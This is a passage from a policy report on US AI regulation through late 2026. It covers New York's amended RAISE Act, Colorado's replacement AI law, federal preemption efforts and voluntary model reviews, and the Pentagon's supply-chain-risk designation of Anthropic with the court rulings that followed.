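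They kept the promise, but a little late. Gounardes's spokesman had said the legislature and governor would not be doing their jobs correctly if the amendment was not finished by 19 March, when the original law was due to take effect. The law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* reports that Hochul signed the amendment on 27 March. The stricter original was therefore apparently in force for eight days, though developers had little reason to prepare for a law that was about to be amended.

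### Hochul's reasons

Hochul wrote that the original bill imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity" (Berman and Oberfield, 2025, *Governor Hochul Signs Cutting-Edge AI*). This is a fair criticism of the ban on dangerous models, because the bill did not say when a risk becomes unreasonable, so a careful developer could still have been unsure whether it could release a model. But the objection doesn't explain why she wanted penalties 90% lower or a threshold based on revenue, since the original penalties and the $100 million threshold were already specific.

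Hochul's approval memo called the agreed changes "clarifications". Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) reproduces her list of them, which includes published safety frameworks, 72-hour incident reports and the new office. The list doesn't mention that the release ban was dropped or that the penalties were lowered. The bill as passed already required developers to publish their safety protocols and report incidents within 72 hours, so only the office was entirely new. Anyone who relied on the memo would have thought Hochul had strengthened the bill.

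The case for matching California's law is better, because large developers already had to comply with SB 53, and a second law with different definitions would have added work without necessarily making anyone safer. The industry group Tech:NYC (2025) welcomed the change for this reason. But New York could have matched California's definitions and still kept its release ban, which had no California equivalent to conflict with.

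### Who spent money, and what it shows

Opponents of the RAISE Act spent fairly modest sums on lobbying while the legislature and the governor considered it. The American Innovators Network, backed by the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, signed contracts worth more than $250,000 with New York lobbying firms in 2025. By early October it had also spent over $100,000 on digital advertisements against the act and other state bills, according to Transformer.

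Both sides also raised money for Hochul's re-election. Dayen reported in *The American Prospect* that Tech:NYC and the investor Ron Conway, who opposed the bill, had recently held fundraisers for her. Assembly member Alex Bores, the bill's other sponsor, held one that raised $250,000, according to Lapowsky. Hochul's spokesperson said that donations do not affect her decisions.

The larger sums went into elections. Leading the Future, which backs AI-friendly candidates, has raised $125 million from donors including OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and the investors Marc Andreessen and Benjamin Horowitz, according to Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election*. Public First Action, which supports more regulation, has raised $80 million, half of it from Anthropic.

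The two sides fought hardest over Bores, who ran for Congress in Manhattan. Transformer's *What Alex Bores’ defeat tells us about AI politics* gives the main dollar amounts.

| Group | Position | Spending |
|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future | Against Bores | Over $8 million |
| Jobs and Democracy PAC, which Anthropic funds indirectly | For Bores | Over $13 million |
| You Can Push Back, funded by the cryptocurrency executive Chris Larsen | For Bores | $3.3 million |
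| DREAM NYC, backed by AI workers and people with links to the AI safety movement | For Bores | $2.5 million |

Bores lost the June 2026 primary by about four percentage points. He had warned that the spending against him would deter other politicians from regulating AI, according to *A New York House primary has become an AI industry family feud* (Brown, Izaguirre and Riccardi, 2026). The spending may have had that effect, but his defeat is weak evidence that industry money decides elections. Groups that supported AI safety spent more than twice as much as Leading the Future did, and the winner, Micah Lasher, had at least $10 million in backing from Michael Bloomberg. Lasher also distanced himself from both AI camps in his victory speech.

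Almost all of this spending came too late to affect the RAISE Act directly, but the threat of it was present earlier. Leading the Future began targeting Bores in November 2025, and its first attack ad appeared the same week as Hochul's rewrite. One of Lapowsky's anonymous sources had a "gut reaction" that the group had scared Hochul.

That is a guess, and some of the evidence points the other way. Lapowsky's sources also said that Hochul's proposal went further than Tech:NYC had asked, and that the group had preferred some of the RAISE Act's wording to California's. Hochul would have had no reason to exceed the group's requests if she was only doing what the industry's New York lobby wanted. Gounardes, who took part in the negotiations, gives better evidence of pressure. He said that he and his colleagues felt "a lot of pressure" from venture capitalists, and that Hochul's office would not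 give up the California approach. This shows that investors pressured the legislators, but not why Hochul took her position.

### Colorado replaces a law that never started

Colorado's law, SB 24-205, covered "high-risk" AI systems that help decide, for example, who gets a job, a loan or a home. Developers of these systems and businesses that used them had to take reasonable care to protect people from algorithmic discrimination. Only the attorney general could enforce the law, with penalties of up to $20,000 per violation (Cahill, 2026, *xAI Sues To Enjoin Colorado's AI Act Before June 30 Effective Date*). The law mattered to a frontier developer mainly if customers used its models for such decisions.

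| Date | Decision | Start of the rules |
|---|---|---|
| 17 May 2024 | Governor Jared Polis signs SB 24-205 | 1 February 2026 |
| August 2025 | A special session postpones it | 30 June 2026 |
| 14 May 2026 | Polis signs SB 26-189, which replaces it | 1 January 2027 |

Polis signed the law with "reservations" about its effect on innovation and competition, and asked legislators to revisit it in 2025. They could not agree on changes in the regular session, and in the special session they agreed only to delay the law, according to Consumer Finance Monitor's *Colorado Rewrites Its Landmark AI Law* (2026). KUNC's *Elon Musk's xAI sues Colorado over AI consumer protection law* (2026) lists five other senior Democrats who pressed for that delay, including Phil Weiser, the attorney general who would have had to enforce the law.

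On 17 March 2026 a working group convened by Polis published a plan for a new law. Three weeks later xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, sued Weiser to block the existing law. It argued that the law would unconstitutionally force it to change the answers its chatbot Grok gives. It also argued that the law was too vague, regulated conduct outside Colorado, and treated people unequally by exempting efforts to increase diversity. xAI quoted Polis's criticisms of the law in its complaint. On 27 April a federal magistrate judge suspended enforcement, and the US Justice Department also joined the case, according to Enterprise DNA.

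The legislature passed the replacement about a month after xAI sued. The lawsuit cannot have started the rewrite, because the working group had already published its plan, but it may have helped the replacement pass. Legislators who wanted to keep the old law would have had to defend it in court with a governor who disliked it and an attorney general who had asked for its delay.

Colorado's new law covers automated tools that "materially influence" important decisions. It imposes transparency and documentation duties on businesses and gives consumers certain rights, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026). It drops the duty of care against algorithmic discrimination, as Ropes & Gray's *Colorado Scales Back AI Law with Targeted Implications for Health Care* (2026) explains. It also drops mandatory impact assessments and risk-management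 programmes. Shook, Hardy & Bacon's *Colorado Hits Reset on AI Regulation* adds that developers are now liable only for uses they intended, marketed or agreed to by contract.

In early December 2026 Colorado therefore still had no general AI law in effect, more than two and a half years after Polis signed the first one. The replacement is due to start on 1 January 2027, but its enforcement depends on rules the attorney general must write. *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit* (Mills, 2026) reported in October that enforcement was still suspended and that a hearing on the proposed rules was set for 26 October. In July, after the old law's repeal, a federal proposal against state AI laws still singled it out, according to *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology* (Sequeira, 2026).

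### What survived, and why

In both states, duties to disclose survived better than duties to make systems safer. New York kept the requirements to publish frameworks and report incidents but dropped the release ban. Colorado kept transparency requirements but dropped the duty of care.

Vagueness is part of the explanation. A company can easily tell whether it has published a document, but it can't be sure what counts as "reasonable care" or "unreasonable risk" until a court or regulator decides. But the legislatures could have kept these duties and had an agency define them, since New York gave its new office the power to write rules and Colorado required its attorney general to write them. The burden on developers probably mattered too. Large developers already had to publish frameworks in California, so New York's version required little more of them, whereas a release ban could have stopped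 them from releasing a product.

Supporters say the bargains saved laws that might otherwise have failed. Bores argued that New York had proved SB 53 was "not the ceiling". Gounardes called the result the strongest law in the country and said he would try to restore the lost provisions later. In Colorado, the new law had broad support from both parties, according to CBS News' *Colorado governor signs new AI regulation bill to replace 2024 law*. The law firm Taft's *Colorado Act Legislation* describes it as the outcome of years of negotiation between consumer advocates and groups worried about costs.

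EPIC, a privacy advocacy group, objects in *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* (2026) that Colorado removed important safety and testing requirements. One of Lapowsky's sources saw little difference between Hochul's first proposal and a veto, because the proposal mostly repeated rules that California already imposed on the same companies.

The supporters are right that New York's final law is better than a veto. It gives a second attorney general the power to act, and the new office could use its rule-making power to require earlier warnings. The same argument is harder to make for Colorado, because the alternative to a new bill was the law already passed, which would have taken effect on 30 June unless a court had blocked it. Supporters of the new bill have to argue that the old law was unworkable or would have lost in court, and nobody can now test either claim.

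### Loosening a law before anyone relies on it

Legislators who change a law before it takes effect can fix an obvious defect before it harms anyone, and while companies have spent less on complying. If Colorado's legislators had found the same problems in 2028, businesses would have had to dismantle compliance programmes they had spent two years building.

Reopening a law before it takes effect is also politically easier, for a worse reason. Once a law is in force, some people have something to lose, as the English Crown's lenders did. They might include a rejected job applicant who has used the law to challenge a decision, or a regulator with cases under way. A law that has not taken effect has supporters, but few people can point to something it has done for them.

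The lack of experience also makes the arguments harder to judge. Before a law takes effect, opponents can predict that it will drive companies away, as many in the technology industry did in Colorado, and supporters cannot yet answer with evidence of its effects. Once the law is in force, both sides have to account for that evidence. Regulators may find that a duty is useless, which is a good reason to drop it, or that companies can meet it cheaply.

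Each delay also rewards companies that did not prepare. A business that spent money to meet Colorado's original February 2026 deadline gained nothing over a competitor that waited. Now that the date has changed twice, waiting looks sensible, and the less companies prepare, the easier it is to argue that they need more time.

A long gap between when a law passes and when it takes effect gives opponents more chances to reopen it. Colorado's gap was more than 20 months, which included a full regular legislative session and a special one. New York's original bill allowed only 90 days, but the short gap did little to protect the bill because Hochul had secured the rewrite before she signed.

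## The White House cancels federal AI rules and challenges state laws

New York and Colorado loosened their own laws. The White House has tried to loosen both federal and state AI rules. President Trump cancelled the main federal duties on frontier developers by executive order on his first day back in office. State laws have proved much harder to remove. By the end of November 2026, Congress had passed no statute to override them, and no court had accepted the administration's arguments against them.

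### A federal duty that rested on one signature

President Biden signed Executive Order 14110, on safe and trustworthy AI, on 30 October 2023. It relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the government demand information from industry for national defence. Companies developing the most powerful models had to tell the Commerce Department about their training plans, their protections for model weights and the results of their safety tests, but the order did not let the government block a release. The reporting requirement initially applied to models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, or 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. California later used the 10^26 threshold in SB 53.

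In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a regulation that would have made these reports quarterly. It had not finished the rule when Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025. Three days later Trump signed a replacement that told agencies to put innovation and lighter regulation first (Mondaq, *Navigating The Emerging Federal-State AI Showdown*, 2026). His administration never issued the reporting rule, and because the proposal had never been binding, it did not have to be repealed or its abandonment justified.

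### How much a regulation would have helped

The Administrative Procedure Act governs agencies, and the Supreme Court has held that the president is not one. A president can therefore cancel an executive order without inviting public comments or giving reasons. To repeal a regulation, an agency generally has to seek comments first and then explain its decision, just as it does to issue one.

The leading case is *Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association v. State Farm* (1983), about a rule that required new cars to have airbags or automatic seatbelts. The Reagan administration's road safety agency repealed the rule before it took effect, because it expected carmakers to install mostly automatic belts that people could detach, so the rule might save few lives. The Supreme Court held that a repeal must meet the same standard of reasoning as a new rule, and that this one did not. The Court said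 that if detachable belts were the problem, the agency should at least have considered requiring airbags.

In *FCC v. Fox Television Stations* (2009), the Supreme Court limited how much an agency has to explain when it changes policy. The FCC had begun to treat isolated swear words as violations after years of tolerating them. The Court held that an agency must acknowledge the change, stay within the law and give good reasons, but doesn't have to prove that the new policy is better than the old one. It must give a more detailed explanation if it contradicts its own earlier findings or if the change disrupts serious reliance on the old policy.

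If the Commerce Department had finished the reporting rule in December 2024, the new administration could not have removed it on its first day, and would have had to address the department's earlier finding that the government needed the information for national defence. But Congress could have cancelled the rule under the Congressional Review Act, which requires only simple majorities and the president's signature to cancel a recent regulation. The rule would have been recent enough, and Republicans controlled both chambers in 2025.

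It is also unclear who would have sued over a badly reasoned repeal. Insurers challenged the seatbelt decision because they paid for injuries. The AI reports would have gone confidentially to the government, so few people outside it could have shown a specific injury from losing the reports. A final rule would probably have stayed in force months longer than the order did, but it might not have lasted the year.

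### The AI Safety Institute changes its name and mission

Biden's Commerce Department also created the AI Safety Institute, which tested models and wrote guidance but could not regulate anyone. In August 2024 Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to give it access to their major new models before and after release.

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed the U.S. AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in June 2025, saying that people had used national security as a cover for censorship and regulation. Its new mission is to be the industry's main contact for voluntary testing, with a focus on cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons. It also evaluates foreign models and opposes foreign rules that the administration considers burdensome to American companies.

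The testing continued under the new name. In June 2026 the center was working voluntarily with OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026). An agreement may commit a company to provide certain kinds of access, but no federal law requires a developer to sign one or to hold back a model that tests badly.

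### Voluntary reviews and a "morally binding" accord

Federal policy became more cautious in 2026. In April, Anthropic limited the release of its Mythos Preview model because it was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws, which alarmed officials. On 2 June Trump signed an order asking developers to let the government examine their most powerful models before release. The order allows up to 30 days for this, down from 90 in an earlier version that he had postponed, according to Prairie Public's *Trump signs AI safety order seeking voluntary review of new models* (2026). It states that its testing provisions do not authorise mandatory licensing.

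Mondaq's *White House Issues Executive Order On AI And Cybersecurity* (2026) explains the procedure. A developer submits a model, and officials use a classified benchmark of hacking ability to decide whether to designate it a "covered frontier model". If they do, the government gets its 30 days before the developer shares the model with other trusted partners, whom the government helps choose. The order gives no criteria for choosing them.

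The administration met the largest developers at the White House in early August (Nolan, 2026, *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy*). It finalised its framework for testing AI models that month but still had not published it in September (CBS News, 2026, *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*). An ethics watchdog has sued for records of what it calls a "secret de facto regulatory regime" (Law360, *Watchdog Sues To Unmask Feds' 'Secret' Frontier AI Review*).

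The good reasons for keeping a test of hacking ability secret don't obviously apply to the whole framework. If developers feel unable to refuse, the government has informally tightened its policy, and outsiders cannot see by how much; otherwise, the framework may change little. Either way, this president or the next can revoke the order as easily as Trump revoked Biden's.

On 29 September, SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("Super Intelligence" is the administration's preferred term for AI). Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) lists four layers of control that the companies promised: internal monitoring of their models, a team to check the monitoring, an independent external auditor, and a board committee to oversee both. Officials met the companies again on 3 December. The companies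 agreed to hire auditors by the end of the year and to have minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026).

The accord has no enforcement mechanism. Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) reports that Trump called it "morally binding". It could still gain some legal force, because the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against companies that deceive the public and has long used that power against companies that broke their own privacy policies. A developer that publicly promised an outside audit and then skipped it might face a similar case. The FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, has opened an investigation into several AI companies. He also helps lead the White House's AI task force, so the administration would have a large say in whether anyone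 enforced the promises it negotiated.

By early December 2026, the federal government was asking frontier developers for considerably more than Biden's order had required, but it had not replaced the order's reporting requirement with another binding one.

### A moratorium loses by 99 to 1

As federal duties on AI developers disappeared, states passed their own laws. In 2025 Senator Ted Cruz proposed a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws as part of the Republican budget bill. According to *The Preemption Fight Goes Far Beyond AI. States Must Persist* (Butler, 2025), states that kept enforcing such laws would have lost federal funding. On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 for an amendment by Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, that removed the moratorium from the bill.

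The margin overstates the opposition, because Cruz himself voted to remove the moratorium after a compromise collapsed. But its supporters clearly lacked a majority. They failed again when they tried to add preemption to the annual defence bill, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026).

Trump then acted without Congress, issuing the order *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025) on 11 December 2025. It calls for a "minimally burdensome" national framework. Until one exists, the order directs federal agencies to act against state laws they consider onerous.

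### Why the order cannot override state law

The US Constitution makes federal statutes and treaties supreme over state law. An executive order is neither, so it cannot override state law on its own. A federal agency can override state law by regulation, but only if Congress has given it the authority.

Mondaq's *Inside The DOJ's New AI Litigation Task Force* (2026) contrasts the order with airline deregulation, in which Congress expressly barred states from regulating fares and routes. Congress has passed no such provision for AI. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, an ally of the administration who thinks the White House's proposals could win broad support, has said that the authority to preempt state laws ultimately lies with Congress, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Debate In Congress’s Hands* (2026).

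The order therefore works indirectly, by directing the Justice Department to sue states, the Commerce Department to list onerous laws and withhold money, and the FTC to argue that some state laws conflict with federal law. It also directs the Federal Communications Commission to consider a national disclosure standard for AI models, but the deadline for doing so starts only once the Commerce Department has published its list.

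### Lawsuits

Attorney General Pam Bondi created the AI Litigation Task Force on 9 January 2026. According to CBS News' *DOJ creates task force to challenge state AI regulations*, her memo gave three grounds for challenging state laws: they unconstitutionally regulate interstate commerce, existing federal regulations override them, or they are otherwise illegal.

In April the Justice Department joined xAI's lawsuit against Colorado's law on automated decisions, but its own complaint used a different argument from xAI's. According to National Law Review's *DOJ Intervenes in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado’s ‘Algorithmic Discrimination’ Law* (2026), the department argued that the law, with its exemption for efforts to increase diversity, violated the constitutional guarantee of equal protection by compelling and authorising discrimination. A victory on that ground would have done little to threaten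 laws like SB 53, which don't concern race or sex.

Colorado replaced the law before any court ruled on the department's argument, so the administration got much of what it wanted in that state but no precedent to use elsewhere.

The second case challenges Minnesota's ban on AI tools that create realistic intimate images of people, which carries penalties of $500,000 per violation. xAI sued on 27 July 2026, five days before the ban took effect, arguing that it violated free speech. In August, the Justice Department filed a statement supporting xAI, according to Raw Story's *Trump DOJ sides with Elon Musk in fight against nudify ban* (2026).

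The court refused to suspend the ban, mainly because xAI had waited almost three months after the law was signed and had not shown that it would suffer irreparable harm, as AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison* explains. xAI has appealed. The decision does not establish that the ban is constitutional.

Trump's order exempts child safety laws from the preemption law he wants Congress to pass. The exemption covers only that proposal, so it doesn't prevent the Justice Department from opposing child safety laws in court.

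### Broadband money

The order threatens states' funding from a $42.45 billion programme to extend high-speed internet access. States with onerous AI laws are to lose their share of the money left over after construction, as far as federal law allows. About $21 billion of the programme's money remained in September 2026, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Some Remaining BEAD Funds to be Used on New Bidding Round* (2026), and the administration had set aside some of it for more construction. The order also directs agencies to consider making other grants conditional on a state's promise not to enforce its AI laws.

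The Commerce Department was due to list the state AI laws it considered onerous by 11 March, according to Axios' *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law* (2026). At the end of September it still had not issued rules for spending leftover money from the BEAD broadband program, which were supposed to say which states it would exclude. Six senators, including two Republicans, asked it to hurry. Keith (2026), in *Senators Press NTIA on BEAD Non-Deployment Funds*, reports that New Hampshire alone was waiting for nearly $200 million.

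The delay had kept the money from states whether or not they had AI laws. It may also have prolonged the threat. A state can hardly challenge its exclusion in court before the department excludes it, but its legislators still have to consider how much funding a new AI law might cost the state.

A state denied broadband funding because of its AI laws would have grounds to challenge the decision. Congress can attach conditions to federal grants, and in *South Dakota v. Dole* (1987) the Supreme Court allowed it to withhold some highway money from states with a drinking age below 21. But Congress wrote no condition about AI laws into the broadband programme, and the Senate had rejected a similar one by 99 to 1.

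### The FTC's theory of conflict

On 1 July 2026 the FTC voted 2 to 0 to seek comments on a policy statement about AI and deception. The FTC's position is that federal law implicitly overrides a law like Colorado's where the two conflict, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

The argument is that a developer who sells a model as accurate deceives customers if a state requires it to change the model's answers to avoid discrimination. The developer could not then obey both the state law and the federal ban on deception, so the state law would have to give way.

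The second step is the weak point. The FTC is targeting *undisclosed* steering of answers, according to Mondaq's *AI* (2026). A developer that can avoid deceiving anyone by disclosing the change can usually comply with both laws. The privacy group EPIC also argues that the FTC has no authority to preempt state law. A policy statement would not bind a court, although companies might take it as a warning.

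### Congress considers a ceiling, then a floor

In March 2026 the White House published the outline of a federal law it wanted Congress to pass. The law would stop states from regulating AI development or penalising developers when other people misuse their products, according to the Los Angeles Times' *White House moves to strip California and other states of AI regulation* (2026). States would keep their general laws on fraud and consumer protection, and would still decide where data centres are built.

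The most developed proposal came from Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat. On 4 June they released a 269-page draft that would block state laws on AI development for three years while imposing federal duties on the largest developers. They later divided the draft into separate bills and put the safety rules in the FRONTIER Act, which they introduced on 23 July. That bill had not had a hearing by mid-September, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026).

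The June draft was stricter than existing state laws in some ways and weaker in others, so this kind of preemption does not simply loosen the rules.

| | Federal draft, June 2026 | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incident reports | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent danger | 15 days, or 24 hours | 72 hours, or 24 hours |
| Outside audits | Every six months | Not required | Not required |
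| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation per day | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million |

The daily penalty could be large enough to make a developer run its safety tests. The hypothetical developer from earlier examples would gain $60 million by skipping three months of tests and lose $55 million from damage to its reputation. If a court treated the skipped tests as one violation lasting 90 days, the maximum penalty would be $90 million. With a one-in-four chance of paying it, the developer's expected loss, including the reputational damage, would be $77.5 million. That exceeds the gain, so the developer would run the tests.

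New York could keep its 72-hour deadline if federal law sets a floor, but would have to accept the 15-day deadline if it sets a ceiling. The FRONTIER Act as introduced is closer to a ceiling, because it bars states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on developers in risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. On 19 November Trahan proposed changing it to a floor, so that more protective state laws would survive, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). Under a floor, someone would have to decide whether to compare whole laws or individual provisions, since a state can be stricter on deadlines and weaker on audits.

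Trahan's position improved after the November elections, which gave Democrats at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate from January 2027. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that she may proceed without Obernolte, who has not endorsed the changes. But most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, and Trump could veto a federal floor. Republicans cannot pass a federal ceiling without Democrats. Because each side can block the other, state laws stay in force, unlike Biden's order, which Trump revoked.

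### One standard or fifty

The administration mainly argues that 50 sets of rules make compliance harder, particularly for start-ups, and could make the United States lose its lead over China. It also argues that states sometimes regulate conduct beyond their borders. When Trump signed the December order, he warned that "one hostile actor" among the states could stop a company, according to Broadband Breakfast's *DOJ Launches Task Force to Challenge State AI Regulations* (2026).

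The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade group, counted 1,134 state AI bills in 2025, of which 131 became law. It estimated that preempting state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion by 2035. But more than 90% of that is extra tax revenue that the group expects, based on its own assumptions, from faster adoption of AI.

Conflicting laws can be a problem. The group's chief executive, Matt Schruers, pointed to online safety laws that require companies to verify users' ages but restrict the personal data they can use to do it (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). The argument is much weaker for frontier safety laws. New York's law largely matches California's, and the main duties in both apply only to large developers, so they affect few start-ups. Trump's concern about a single hostile state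 would be more relevant if these laws let states block companies from training or releasing models, but they mostly require disclosure.

Many state officials also want a federal law. In September, a bipartisan group of 26 attorneys general asked Congress to regulate AI immediately, according to the Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Calls on Congress to Protect Americans with Comprehensive Framework* (2026). They asked for federal oversight of safety testing, but also asked Congress to preserve the states' ability to oversee the industry. Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator in Utah, thinks the federal government should handle catastrophic risks that cross state lines. But he objects to a three-year freeze on state laws because "three years is a lifetime in AI".

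The states have the better argument about timing. A strong federal standard might justify overriding state laws, but the December order challenges those laws before any standard exists. If it had succeeded quickly, developers would have had fewer binding rules and only a promise of new ones.

States have kept legislating. Connecticut's governor signed a broad AI law in 2026 after CCIA asked for a veto, and Illinois became the first state to require outside safety audits of frontier models. *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (Levy, 2026) found that legislators were proposing narrower bills, but attributed this to governors who had blocked broader ones. The order may also have discouraged some bills, though there is little evidence of bills that were never introduced. Earlier in 2026, Fiefia withdrew his proposal to require developers to publish safety protocols and report incidents.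 He plans to reintroduce it in the coming session.

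## The Pentagon presses Anthropic to drop limits on military use

The federal government can also use its position as a customer to pressure AI developers. In early 2026 the Pentagon demanded that Anthropic drop its last two limits on military use of Claude. When Anthropic refused, the government ordered federal agencies and defence contractors to cut ties with it. Anthropic sued in two courts and won in one. It has kept both limits, but the Pentagon can still exclude Claude from its own systems and from the work contractors do for it.

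### From a contract to an ultimatum

US intelligence and defence agencies have used Claude since 2024. Anthropic's usage policy for them was looser than its policy for ordinary customers and allowed, for example, offensive cyber operations. It always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons select and attack targets without human control. But Anthropic could not see how the Pentagon used Claude and had no technical means of enforcing the policy (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment*, 2026).

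The Pentagon did not at first treat the limits as a security problem. After 18 months of vetting, it gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance while the limits were in force. In July 2025 it awarded the company a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million.

That autumn the two sides discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's AI platform. The Pentagon insisted that Anthropic remove every restriction and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but kept the two on surveillance and autonomous weapons. On 9 January 2026 Secretary of War Pete Hegseth told officials to put an "any lawful use" clause in every contract for AI services.

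Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, explained the refusal in emails to Emil Michael, the Pentagon official leading the negotiations. Amodei wrote that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, and that AI enabled kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. He repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

Neither side could change the contract alone, so the Pentagon needed Anthropic's consent. It could have accepted a refusal and bought from another supplier. Instead, on 24 February, the day Anthropic published its rewritten safety policy, Hegseth gave Amodei until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept the clause. If Amodei refused, Hegseth threatened to designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk and stop other agencies and the Pentagon's partners from working with it. He also warned that he might use the Defense Production Act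 to compel Anthropic to supply Claude without restrictions. The threats were hard to reconcile, because they implied that Anthropic was both essential and a danger to national security. Amodei publicly refused on 26 February.

### The orders of 27 February

President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology immediately in a social media post at 3:47 p.m. on 27 February, before the deadline. Agencies such as the Pentagon, however, had six months to phase it out. He called Anthropic a "radical left, woke company" and threatened "major civil and criminal consequences" if it did not help with the transition.

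Hegseth posted his own order a little over an hour later. He directed the Pentagon to designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk and declared that no company doing business with the military could conduct "any commercial activity" with Anthropic. Read literally, this barred a company that sold boots to the army from using Claude to write its advertisements.

Agencies began to comply the same day. The Office of Personnel Management blocked access to Claude, and State Department officials were told to cancel "everything with Anthropic ASAP".

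Anthropic accepts that the Pentagon may choose another supplier, and it had offered to help with the switch. It went to court over the penalties added to the loss of the contract. Anthropic estimated that the full set of measures could reduce its 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars". Even $2 billion would be ten times the $200 million maximum value of the July 2025 agreement. Many companies that might give up $200 million to keep a promise would not give up billions.

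The Pentagon also kept negotiating. On 4 March, the day Anthropic received formal notice of its designation, Michael emailed Amodei that "we are very close here". Two days earlier, he had signed off on a memo calling the company an unacceptable threat to national security.

### Two statutes and two courts

Hegseth made the designation under two laws, which Congress wrote eight years apart.

| | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
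|---|---|---|
| Origin | A 2010 measure on defence procurement | The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Who poses the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| What they might do | Sabotage a system, maliciously add unwanted functions or "otherwise subvert" it | Sabotage a product, maliciously add unwanted functions, extract data or "otherwise manipulate" it |
| Where Anthropic challenged it | Federal district court in San Francisco | Federal appeals court in Washington (the D.C. Circuit) |
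| Result | Anthropic won on 27 August 2026 | Anthropic lost on 25 September 2026 |

Anthropic filed two cases on 9 March because its claims had to start in different courts. Under the 2018 law, challenges go straight to the D.C. Circuit and must be filed within 60 days of the notice, as Hickey (2026) explains in *Anthropic Challenges the Pentagon's Supply Chain Risk Determination*. An appeals court generally cannot hear other kinds of claims first, according to Dorf on Law's *Is the Government Punishing Anthropic for Speech?* (2026), so the challenge to Trump's and Hegseth's posts had to start in a district court.

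On 26 March, District Judge Rita Lin suspended Trump's order, Hegseth's order and the designation under § 3252, but on 8 April the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the other designation while it considered the case. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the D.C. Circuit judges weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against judicial interference in how the Pentagon obtained AI during an active military conflict.

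### Judge Lin's ruling

Lin issued a 59-page final decision on 27 August. She ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims without a trial because she found no genuine dispute about the important facts.

Anthropic's first claim was that the government had punished it for its speech, in violation of the First Amendment. Anthropic had to show that it had engaged in protected speech, that the government's actions would deter an ordinary person from speaking, and that its speech was a substantial reason for those actions. The government could still win by proving that it would have taken the same actions if Anthropic had not spoken.

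The Pentagon's best argument was that it acted only after Anthropic refused the contract term, and that a silent refusal would have created the same risk. Lin rejected this because the Pentagon had accepted the limits for two years while praising Claude, and first raised a supply-chain risk after the dispute became public. Lin also cited Hegseth's post, which accused Anthropic of "arrogance" and "corporate virtue-signaling", and Michael's four-page memo, the only analysis behind the designation, which counted the company's "increasingly hostile manner through the press" as part of the risk.

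This is strong evidence that the publicity made the punishment more likely, but weaker evidence that a quiet refusal would have gone unpunished. On 24 February, Hegseth had threatened the designation if Anthropic did not accept the clause. Amodei had already written and spoken publicly about the issue by then, so it is difficult to separate the refusal from the publicity as motives.

Lin also found that the government had denied Anthropic due process. By labelling the company a security risk and barring it from federal work, the government damaged its reputation and took away its right to compete for contracts. Unless there was an emergency, it should therefore have given Anthropic notice and a chance to respond first. A response could have corrected Michael's memo, which warned that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during a military operation. Anthropic cannot access, change or shut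 down a model once the Pentagon has deployed it. The government no longer defended that part of the memo by the time Lin ruled.

Hegseth had also exceeded his powers under the statute, in four ways:

- No law let him forbid contractors to do unrelated business with Anthropic, as the government conceded.
- § 3252 concerns covert acts by an adversary, and Anthropic had insisted openly on a contract term.
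- He had to tell Congress which less intrusive measures he had considered and why they would not work. His six identical letters to congressional committees did not discuss any.
- The Pentagon's own regulations required a risk assessment from its intelligence under secretary. It came from Michael, who was negotiating the contract.

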